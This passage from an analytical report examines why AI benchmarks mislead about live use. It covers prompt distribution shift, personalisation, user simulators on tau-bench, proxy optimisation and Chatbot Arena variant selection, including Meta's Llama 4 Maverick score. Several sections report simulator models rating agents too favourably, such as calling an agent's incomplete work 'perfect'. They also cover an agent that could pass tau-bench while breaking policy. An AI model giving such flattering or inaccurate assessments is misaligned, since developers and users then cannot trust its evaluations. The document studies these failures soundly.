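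f_{t+1} = (αf\* + βf_t) / (1 + δ).

Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by β/(1 + δ). With β = 3, the distance triples each round if there is no penalty (δ = 0) and halves if δ = 5. The model ends up ranking the videos correctly, though it may not get the viewing times right.

Hardt applies the same idea to language models trained partly on text from their predecessors. If 90% of each round's data comes from the current model and 10% from a stable source, the gap between the model and that source shrinks by a tenth per round, so closing 90% of it takes 22 rounds. The frequency of different contexts can change without affecting this result, provided none disappears, because the theory assumes the model can fit each context separately. The result therefore doesn't establish whether the mix of requests settles, and a test set has to match that mix. If outside conditions drift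 arbitrarily, there may be no single stable point, but if they repeat, as with a school year, the successive models can settle into a cycle.

Measuring how current users react to a model may not show how future users will react. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse the case in which both groups respond to a model's predictions. In their worst case, the sampled users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the sample makes the model look better than it is. They prove limits on the resulting error and find a trade-off between changing the world with a model and learning about the world from the data it produces.

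### Measuring the cost of changed prompts

None of the studies of user habits measures how much worse a model performs when its prompts change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tried to measure this with a framework they call LENS. They built 192 settings from the opening prompts and logged answers in WildChat conversations classified as English and dated April 2023 to May 2024. In each setting, a model trained on prompts from one source answered prompts from another.

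For 64 settings, the researchers sorted the conversations by date and cut them into 12 equal parts that they call months, then trained a model on earlier months and tested it on a later one. In 56 settings, they trained on one group of users and tested on another, with groups defined by how early people joined and how many prompts they sent per day. In the remaining 72, they trained on conversations from one place and tested on those from another, using nine places such as California, Paris and Tokyo. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on each of 27 training sets, which produced 81 models.

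Each model was compared with an "oracle", the same pretrained model fine-tuned on data from the same source as the test prompts, excluding those prompts. In the tests of change over time, the oracle's data ran up to and including the test month. Both models answered 100 prompts per setting, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better or declared a tie.

Seegmiller and Preum measured how far the prompts had shifted mainly with MAUVE, a score that other researchers devised to compare machine-written text with human text. MAUVE turns each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning, groups similar vectors into bins, and calculates what share of each collection of prompts falls in each bin. It then blends the two sets of shares in varying proportions and calculates how far each original set diverges from each blend. The score is the area under the curve that these divergences trace. It ranges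 from near 0, when the collections barely overlap, to near 1, when they have nearly the same mix of prompts. Random samples from WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

| Source of shift | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The average loss rate, meaning the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model lost, is 73%. For user groups, the paper gives 87% in some passages and 88% in others. These figures do not measure how far accuracy fell. If the oracle's answers were worth 0.81 to users and the other model's 0.80 on every prompt, a perfect judge would give the other model a loss rate of 100% for a difference of 0.01. The study has no absolute measure of quality, so a high loss rate could reflect either a small, consistent disadvantage or a serious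 failure.

The results for time are much milder than the average suggests, with the older model losing only seven percentage points more often than it won. Its losses tended to grow as the gap between training and test months widened. But the design makes the differences smaller for time than for user groups and places, where the two models learn from separate sources. An oracle for month 7 trains on months 0 to 7, so about half of its examples come from the same period as those of a model trained on months 0 to 3.

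The answers changed along with the prompts. The models learned to imitate the replies OpenAI's models gave at the time, and Zhu and colleagues note that WildChat offered GPT-4 only from October 2023, so an oracle for a late month could learn from more GPT-4 answers than the older model it was compared with. Every comparison across time tests an older model on later prompts, so we cannot tell from these comparisons whether the oracle won because it had seen newer prompts or because it had learned from better answers. Having one fixed model answer all the prompts again before training would separate the two explanations.

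A better teacher cannot explain the results for user groups and places so easily. The study tests every pair in both directions, so a model with better training answers should often have beaten the oracle on the other group's prompts. Models did so in only 1–2% of comparisons. That is surprisingly rare for two copies of the same pretrained model, and the measured shift does not explain it either, because prompts differed less between user groups than over time.

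Repeated prompts may be part of the reason. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but copies of a template with different details filled in would remain, and an oracle could learn the format that the template requires. They found such templates among high-volume users. One of their examples of a later prompt is a long template for writing image descriptions, which Hicke and Tomlinson counted 145,547 times in a larger release of WildChat. The results for the settings based on place may also partly reflect language, since an example from Paris is in French despite the restriction to English. Neither explanation obviously accounts for such lopsided losses across all the groups.

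The three pretrained models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, have 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The largest did no better against its oracle than the smallest. It lost 45% of comparisons over time and 89% of those between user groups, while the smallest lost 44% and 88%. The effect may still be smaller in frontier models. Each LENS model learned to follow instructions from one pass over 5,000 to 10,000 examples from a narrow source, whereas frontier developers train on far more varied prompts and add reinforcement learning. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 also suggest a smaller effect, since shifts in conversations were not the forecasts' main source of error.

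The results apply most directly to a small model that an organisation fine-tunes on its own logs, for example to answer customers, and then opens to a new group of users. Seegmiller and Preum say that specialised models with dedicated users are especially at risk. Even for these models, WildChat is an atypical sample. Hicke and Tomlinson found that its mix of intents was closer to that of Copilot's most active users than to that of its occasional users.

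## What tests leave out about the user: personal history and real conversation

A test that uses the exact words people type can still get different answers from the ones they receive, because chat software puts other text before the latest message. A system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions. Account settings can add what users have written about themselves and the style of reply they prefer. ChatGPT's memory adds stored facts about the user, Gemini can draw on a person's search history, and a long conversation adds its earlier turns. The model's probabilities depend on all of this text, so changing any part of it can change the reply.

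Most benchmarks send each question with none of this context. In the notation used so far, they sample replies to a request r from π(y | r, ∅), where ∅ is an empty context. The replies that people receive in live use follow a mixture over contexts c:

p(y | r) = Σ_c P(c | r) π(y | r, c).

Replies pooled across users can vary much more than the replies any one user sees. Suppose stored memories lead the model to always give answer A to half of its users and answer B to the other half. Each user sees no variation, but the pooled answers split evenly. A test without context measures how the model replies when it has no information about the user, not how it replies to either group.

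### The same question in 800 accounts

In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to enter the same 13 prompts in their own accounts. They recruited participants in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants used GPT-4o mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, opened a new chat for each prompt, and pasted the replies into a survey. The researchers also sent the prompts to the same models through the API, with no account attached.

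Nine prompts were requests for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, restaurants, haircuts and credit cards. Two others were multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and two came from ETHICS, a set of moral judgements. On all nine recommendation prompts, replies from people's accounts were more varied than replies through the API. For example, one prompt was a request for companies the user might like. Tesla appeared in 93% of API replies and Patagonia in 91%, compared with 35% and 37% of replies from people's accounts.

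Whether this variety is good depends on the question. A restaurant recommendation should depend on where someone lives, so a test without context may underrate the live product. But an exam question has the same right answer for everyone. On one MMLU question, people's accounts produced all four options, so some users got wrong answers that the API test never showed. However, Wang and colleagues chose benchmark questions on which the API's answers already varied, so these results don't show how common this is on typical questions.

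The researchers also tried to imitate personal context by adding text before each question. They used random conversations from WildChat, the WildChat conversations most similar to the question, or short invented profiles of a user. Both kinds of WildChat history produced less varied recommendations than real accounts, while the profiles tended to produce more varied ones. Each profile combined a random description of a person with five random personal facts, so it could describe a serving mayor who was also a retired grandparent. Such odd combinations may explain the extra variety. A profile method that matched the variety of real accounts could still produce the wrong recommendations.

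Wang and colleagues tested how context affects benchmark scores by giving 514 MMLU questions to each of two models with ten simulated users. Scores varied more between simulated users than between repeated API runs, and all of Gemini's scores with simulated users were below its API scores. The researchers conclude that personalisation could completely reorder a leaderboard, since the range they saw was comparable to the 3.7 points between first and fifth place on one leaderboard. That doesn't follow from results for two models, because context could lower every model's score by a similar amount and leave the order unchanged.

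They also report that, for 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini's ten replies with a random history included at least one answer that was absent from its ten API replies. Some of these differences would occur by chance. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time has a 40% chance of appearing at least once in ten replies and a 60% chance of being absent from another ten, so it would appear only in the first set 24% of the time. Comparing two sets of ten API replies would show how much of the 23% is due to context.

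The results from real accounts have limits too. Half of the 1,606 people who started the survey dropped out, often because they didn't want to log in or create an account. ChatGPT users were told to switch memory on and invited to fill in their custom instructions, so some accounts may have supplied more personal context than usual. The comparison also can't separate the effect of a person's history from the effect of any instructions and settings the chat product applies to everyone. Participants opened a new chat for each prompt, so the study doesn't measure the effect of earlier turns.

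### How a simulated customer tests an agent

Testing a whole conversation is harder because a stored list of messages can't respond to what the model writes. Developers therefore use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at the company Sierra built *τ-bench*, a widely used test of this kind, for customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each business has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy that the agent must follow.

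In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief. The simulator receives these instructions, which the agent cannot see, and the test proceeds as follows:

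1. The simulator writes Mei's opening message.
2. The agent replies or calls a tool, for example to look up her order. The simulator sees the replies but not the tool calls.
3. After each reply, the simulator takes the conversation so far and writes Mei's next message.
4. The conversation ends when the simulator outputs a stop marker.
5. A program compares the final database with the one correct outcome and searches the agent's messages for the information Mei asked for.

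The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The correct outcome is to return the bottle, and the agent's messages must contain both "54.04" and "41.64". The score is r_action × r_output, where each factor is 1 if its check succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the agent has to pass both checks.

This kind of grading works only if every set of instructions leads to a single outcome. If the instructions omitted a payment method, for instance, the simulator might choose a different one on each run and the final databases would differ. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trials and rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguity. The resulting tasks can be graded objectively and with little effort, but they include no customers who are still deciding what they want. An agent could also get a perfect score while breaking the policy, for example by processing a return without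 asking the customer to confirm it.

### Simulated customers compared with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulator with people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific to play the customers. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. They then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

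The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people, but it did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one. The simulated customers wrote longer, more polite messages than people did and gave information earlier. Among people, 29.0% of messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% when GPT-4o was the simulator. A word such as "please" or "thanks" appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. In a task about returning an air purifier, one person, when asked for identification, wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and finished in three turns.

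The researchers summarise the differences in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, with six equally weighted parts. Four cover behaviour: communication style (D1), how users give information (D2), how they handle clarification (D3) and how they react to errors (D4). Each is the average of several comparisons between a simulator's rate M for some feature and the human rate H:

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

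GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Another part uses the expected calibration error (ECE). The researchers sort tasks into five bands of difficulty, find the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people in each band, and average these differences, weighting each band by its number of tasks. The last part uses the mean absolute error (MAE) between a model's ratings of the conversations and people's own ratings. The index is then

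USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 − ECE) + 100(1 − MAE)] / 6.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the three groups with one another. Dividing each difference by six gives each part's contribution to the gap.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 7.1 |
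| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 1.9 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 2.3 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 1.0 |
| Task outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 0.6 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 3.9 |
| Whole index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 16.7 |

Communication style, which includes message length and the use of dashes, accounts for more than two fifths of the gap, while task outcomes account for very little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same calibration error as people (0.081) but scored only 60.3 on the index. The calibration error is therefore more useful than the index to a developer who mainly wants an accurate success rate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting behaviour, outcomes and ratings separately. They also found that a more capable model isn't necessarily a better simulator. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 on the index, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

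Simulators often rate the agent as well as converse with it, and these ratings were too favourable. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the scale, and its overall ratings were too high by 18%. However, it rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

The automatic database check didn't match people's judgements either. People considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. The check isn't wrong in every such case, because a customer can't see the database and may be satisfied even when the agent has changed the wrong order. τ-bench does have known errors in its tasks and grading, though.

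The people in this study were also a proxy for real customers, since they were paid to play the role and had no purifier to return. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also used GPT-5 to remove conversations with poor role-play or careless survey answers, which probably excluded some of the confused and inattentive behaviour that a real service has to handle. That would make the agent's success rate with people too high. But people playing a role can also misread their instructions, whereas real customers usually know what they want, and that would make it too low. So we can't tell from this study whether the agent would succeed more or less than 63.6% of the time with real customers.

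### Errors that differ between groups

If simulators resemble some people more than others, their errors will vary between users. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested this with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They ran τ-bench's shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then selected 18 tasks, three at each possible success rate from 0% to 100%. Each participant did four of these tasks with the same GPT-4o agent. Most groups had about 40 people.

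American participants succeeded 45.2% of the time, with a calibration error of 15.1 percentage points. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that the agent had never completed with the simulator, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. A task that the agent completes 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing in all five runs (0.7⁵), so some of the tasks in the 0% group were probably easier than they looked. This selection effect doesn't explain the gap at 60%. The average over all shop tasks was about 68%, so new simulated runs of the tasks in the 60% group should score slightly higher, not lower.

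The choice of tasks can't explain differences between groups either, since everyone drew from the same 18 tasks. The table shows participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group the researchers recruited in every country.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Calibration error (points) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
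| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The evidence is strongest for the two American dialect groups, which also included older participants. Across all ages, speakers of Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time and speakers of African American Vernacular English 39.4%. The difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The calibration error was 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for African American Vernacular English speakers. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries. With about 27 conversations per group at each level of difficulty, even a perfect simulator would show a calibration error of roughly five points by chance, so the ordering of India, Kenya and Nigeria means little.

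An average success rate can hide these errors. The 18 tasks have an average simulated success rate of exactly 50% by design, close to the 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English. The calibration error for these speakers is still 11.7 points, because the simulator underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones to see who had caused the failure. They blamed the customer alone in 62.2% of the human conversations and 40.0% of the simulated ones. Some of the human errors would occur in a real shop, where customers misunderstand questions and forget details. Others may come from participants misreading their role. The study can't separate the two.

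### When a simulator is still useful

Simulators are cheap and fast, whereas Seshadri and colleagues expected a participant to need 35 to 40 minutes for just four tasks. A simulator can also repeat the same customer many times, which makes reliability measurable. If an agent completes a task in c of n attempts, Yao and colleagues estimate the chance that it succeeds k times in a row as

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

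where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c, and then average over tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts gets 20/56 for three in a row, or about 36%. Such a measurement is hard to make with people, who learn from each attempt.

Simulators can also reveal failures before customers encounter them, and simulated continuations of conversations have improved forecasts of live experiments. If most simulators make the agent's job easier, a failure in simulation should be more informative than a success. This is only a rough guide, because people working with the agent succeeded in nearly a third of attempts at tasks it had never completed with the simulator. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

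Telling a simulator to behave more like a person may not help. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its messages became less uniformly polite, but the rates at which it used dashes and expressed uncertainty moved further from the human rates. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

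Training has shown more promise. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (June 2026) describes rewarding a small model for replies that a judge can't distinguish from a real user's. It reports that this made replies more human-like than other training methods did, and that much larger models without this training, such as GPT-5, were little better than the small model before training.

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter simulator at Meta on human conversations, some of which included people's own accounts of what they were thinking. They then rewarded it for showing 13 kinds of difficult behaviour at suitable moments, such as adding requirements late or refusing to clarify a request. On τ-bench, its calibration error was 0.069, compared with 0.188 when GPT-5.5 was the simulator. It scored 80.17 on a version of the User-Sim Index that leaves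 out ratings, so this score isn't directly comparable with DeepSeek's 76.0.

The calibration result may depend on an unequal comparison. Phan and colleagues report that their agent, GPT-5.5, succeeded with people 63.6% of the time. Zhou, Sun and colleagues report the same rate for GPT-5.2, and the human scores for behaviour also match. If Phan and colleagues reused the earlier human conversations, then GPT-5.5 succeeded with their simulator about as often as GPT-5.2 did with people. In that case, if GPT-5.5, the newer model, would do better with people, the simulator is too difficult rather than well calibrated.

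Phan and colleagues also trained agents with the simulator. These agents scored an average of 29.5 across nine other simulators, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the customer. This is good evidence that the training carries over to other simulators, but the test included no human customers. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a simulator more directly, by how well an assistant trained with it performs when people use it.

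A simulator can also do well on an index while failing at something the index doesn't measure. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into a simulator, such as pursuing the wrong goal, favouring one agent or approving broken work. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of them. Three other sets of measures each detected five or six. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but the researchers designed them after seeing what the others missed.

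Some of these faults also occur without anyone introducing them. In one test, a simulated user asked two agents for a video channel's logo and banner. One agent produced image files and the other only wrote prompts for an image generator, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also tested six simulators against 351 sessions in which people had used agents for their own projects, such as building apps and games, which avoids the problem of role-play. MIMESIS came last overall, though it had more limited inputs than some other simulators and the work was very different from customer service. The researchers also compared the simulators' rankings of nine agents with a ranking based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent. The best simulator put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as the real users' reactions did. Claude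 Sonnet 4.6 labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so any bias it has towards particular agents could inflate the agreement.

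## What optimisation does when the proxy has the wrong mix

A test set with the wrong mix of requests can lead a developer to release the worse of two finished models, as happened with models A and B. If the developer also uses that mix to build a model, it affects what the model becomes good at. During training, each update averages over a batch of prompts, so a subject that supplies 80% of the prompts usually has far more influence than one that supplies 20%. Training also produces many checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and the developer may keep the one with the best proxy score. Between training runs, the developer uses proxy scores to help decide which data to buy and which weaknesses to work on.

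### Dividing effort between two skills

Suppose a developer has one unit of effort to divide between mathematics and writing. Effort b on a subject produces a performance of √b, so each further bit of effort adds less than the one before. Suppose also that skills do not transfer, meaning that work on one subject does nothing for the other. The proxy gives mathematics a weight of 80%, but mathematics makes up only 10% of live use. If b is the effort spent on mathematics, the proxy score and the live value are

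S = 0.8√b + 0.2√(1 − b) and V = 0.1√b + 0.9√(1 − b).

S is highest when moving a little effort from one subject to the other no longer changes it, which happens when 0.8/√b = 0.2/√(1 − b). Performance in mathematics is then four times performance in writing, and mathematics receives 16 times as much effort.

| Developer's choice | Effort on maths | Proxy score | Live value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the proxy | 94% | 0.82 | 0.32 |
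| Equal split | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Best for live use | 1% | 0.29 | 0.91 |

A developer who moves from an equal split to the proxy's optimum gains 0.12 on the proxy but loses 0.39 in live value, and would mistake this for progress if they saw only the proxy.

The loss can be hard to notice when the budget is also growing. Every figure in the table rises with the square root of the budget, so a developer who optimises for the wrong mix still sees the product improve from year to year, but more slowly than it could. In this example, the developer would need about five times the budget to match the live value of an equal split.

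The same calculation works for any number of subjects. If subject k has a share p_k of live use and a weight q_k in the proxy, optimising the proxy yields this fraction of the best possible live value:

Σ p_k q_k / (√Σ p_k² × √Σ q_k²).

This is the cosine similarity between the two mixes, here 0.35. Small mismatches cause only small losses by this measure. The three collections of real questions in the climate study had topic similarities of 0.94 to 0.98, so a model optimised for one collection would lose at most 6% on another.

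OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a real choice of this kind at a meeting with developers, after users had complained that GPT-5.2's writing was harder to read than GPT-4.5's. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that he said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". Altman didn't attribute this to benchmarks, and he thought the priority was justified. Writing makes up a much larger share of ChatGPT messages than programming does, but the balance is different for companies that use coding agents.

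### Choosing the best of many variants

A developer can also fit a model to a proxy without training on it, by testing many variants and keeping the one that scores highest. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only because of normally distributed noise. On average, the highest score will be about two standard deviations above the mean. The expected lead is about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 variants and about 2.2 with 50. This lead is entirely noise, so if the developer tested the winner again, its expected score would be the same as the other variants'.

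Real variants also differ in quality, and some of those differences exist only on the proxy. Let the measured score of variant k be

s_k = g_k + a_k + e_k,

where g_k is its quality in live use, a_k is any extra advantage on the proxy's own prompts, and e_k is noise. If the three parts are independent and normally distributed, each contributes to the winner's expected lead in proportion to its variance. With standard deviations of 10 points for g, 20 for a and 10 for e, the best of 27 variants leads the average by about 49 points. About 8 of these come from better live performance, 33 from the advantage on the proxy's prompts and 8 from luck.

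Measuring again with new prompts removes the 8 points due to luck, but the 33 points remain as long as those prompts come from the same mix. The developer has still gained 8 points in live use, which is better than choosing at random. Selection becomes harmful when the variants that do better on the proxy's prompts do worse on other requests, as in the budget example.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

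Developers have selected variants in this way on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into scores. This method gives each language model i a strength π_i, and the chance that i beats j is π_i / (π_i + π_j). A language model that leads another by 100 points beats it about 64% of the time.

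*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The paper acknowledges that many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

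LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any developer may submit private variants and that this policy has been public since March 2024. It also disputes how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replies that the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It puts the real effect at around 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

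The researchers' experiment on the live site supports a figure closer to LMArena's. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a 95% interval of roughly 21 points either way, so the difference is ordinary noise, as LMArena points out. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 11 points, which would give the best of 27 identical copies a lead of about 22 points. LMArena's estimate implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is plausible if each variant receives more votes. Luck alone therefore seems to add 10 or 20 points, which can be worth several places in the ranking but is far less than 100 points.

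Luck explains the second half of the experiment less well. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both strong candidates for release on internal tests. They scored 1059 and 1097, a gap of just over two standard errors, with nine models between them. The site's visitors probably did prefer the higher-scoring version, and new votes would not remove that advantage. LMArena argues that any substantial rise must come from a better model and that helping developers find their best one is good. This is right if "better" means better on the site's mix of prompts and voters.

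That mix is unusual. Visitors tend to be software developers, who may pose more puzzles and mathematical problems than other people, and the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters. The mix also changes over time. Russian prompts rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues simulated four models while the mix of tasks changed, and found that withdrawing one model halfway through altered the final ranking, because its results came only from the earlier mix. They counted 205 models on the real site that had almost stopped appearing in comparisons.

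Some companies learn much more than others about what visitors ask. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. A company that runs its own models for the site sees every prompt they receive. This is useful partly because some prompts recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A company could also use the data without training on it directly, for example to decide how much weight to give each of its other data sources.

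To estimate how useful the site's data is for training, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a Cohere model with seven billion parameters. They kept the amount of training constant and changed only the share of examples from the site. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instruction following, mathematics, code and several languages. They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from the site, where GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested them on MMLU, which measures academic knowledge.

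| Training data from the site | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is a relative gain of 112%, but scores on MMLU did not improve. Since the amount of training was fixed, data from the site displaced other data, much as mathematics displaces writing in the budget example. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, which don't represent live use, so data from the site may still have improved answers to ordinary requests that neither test includes.

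LMArena objects that the 112% is not a gain on its leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses fixed prompts and a model as judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and the leaderboard, but that may not hold for models trained on data from the site, since GPT-4o might judge what those models have learned differently from human voters. The experiment is good evidence that training on such data raises scores on similar prompts, but it doesn't show how many places a developer would gain on the leaderboard.

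### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on the leaderboard for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. Developers who downloaded Maverick received a different version. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an unnamed provider that tested 27 private variants and then took second place with one public model.

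LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site, where The Decoder (2025) found it in 32nd place on 12 April. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had labelled the model "Experimental" and that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Meta described the model as one of several versions it was trying out. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

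Meta's announcement combined two problems. Meta optimised on a proxy by customising a model for the site's voters, and it advertised that model's score beside a different model. This substitution would be misleading even if the proxy matched live use perfectly. The fall from second to 32nd place gives a rough idea of how much customisation can achieve on the leaderboard, but not of which version would have served Meta's users better, since both positions come from the same visitors and prompts. Ranks also exaggerate differences in quality, because neighbouring models often have very similar scores.

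### How the leaderboard's rules changed

LMArena, now called Arena, has changed several of its methods since the dispute. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in July 2025 it tightened its limits on how often the most repeated prompts count. These limits filter out about 10% of votes. Later that month it adopted an improved weighting scheme to offset the unequal number of comparisons per model. Since September 2025 it has marked scores based on votes from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the model's public release. In November it added leaderboards for eight occupational fields, so a law firm can look at results for legal prompts instead of the overall mix.

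In May 2026, Arena also changed the overall mix by starting to count votes from ordinary chats on its site that it had turned into comparisons between two models. These comparisons follow earlier turns in the chat, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding. They may resemble real use more closely, but including them can change a model's score even if the model stays the same.

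Arena has also responded to the Maverick case. Its April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require a developer who wants a score listed before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

Singh and colleagues had asked for more than this: they wanted Arena to publish every variant's score and limit each provider to perhaps three variants at a time. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow multiple private variants within the system's capacity, and Arena still gives their results and conversation data to the developer privately. Willison had criticised the operators' first response for not addressing this point, since developers have an incentive to submit dozens of models and reveal only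 the best. The current rules deal well with lucky scores and substituted models but do little about variants that are better only on Arena's prompts.

### Whether abilities rise together

The main objection to the budget example's conclusion is that the example assumes skills do not transfer, whereas language models usually improve at many things at once. Suppose half of the effort on each subject also counts towards the other. The best plan for the proxy is then to spend everything on mathematics, which gives a live value of 0.74. An equal split gives 0.87, and the best split for live use gives 0.97. Optimising the proxy therefore achieves 76% of the best possible live value, up from 35% without transfer. With complete transfer, the mix would not matter.

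Models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and concluded that current ways of reporting scores understate how closely benchmarks are related.

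Other researchers have looked for a single ability behind the scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmarks, called a component, that accounts for the most variation between models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one such component explains 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a much broader set of tests, and its component explains about half. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to changes in which models researchers include and to benchmark sets that cover too few kinds of task.

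These figures partly reflect the passage of time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so a sample that spans several years will show high correlations even if each year's models have different strengths. Epoch AI warns of this in its own results. Krakauer's component explains 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards. Newer models could be more specialised, but four models are too few to establish this. With only four, one component would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were unrelated.

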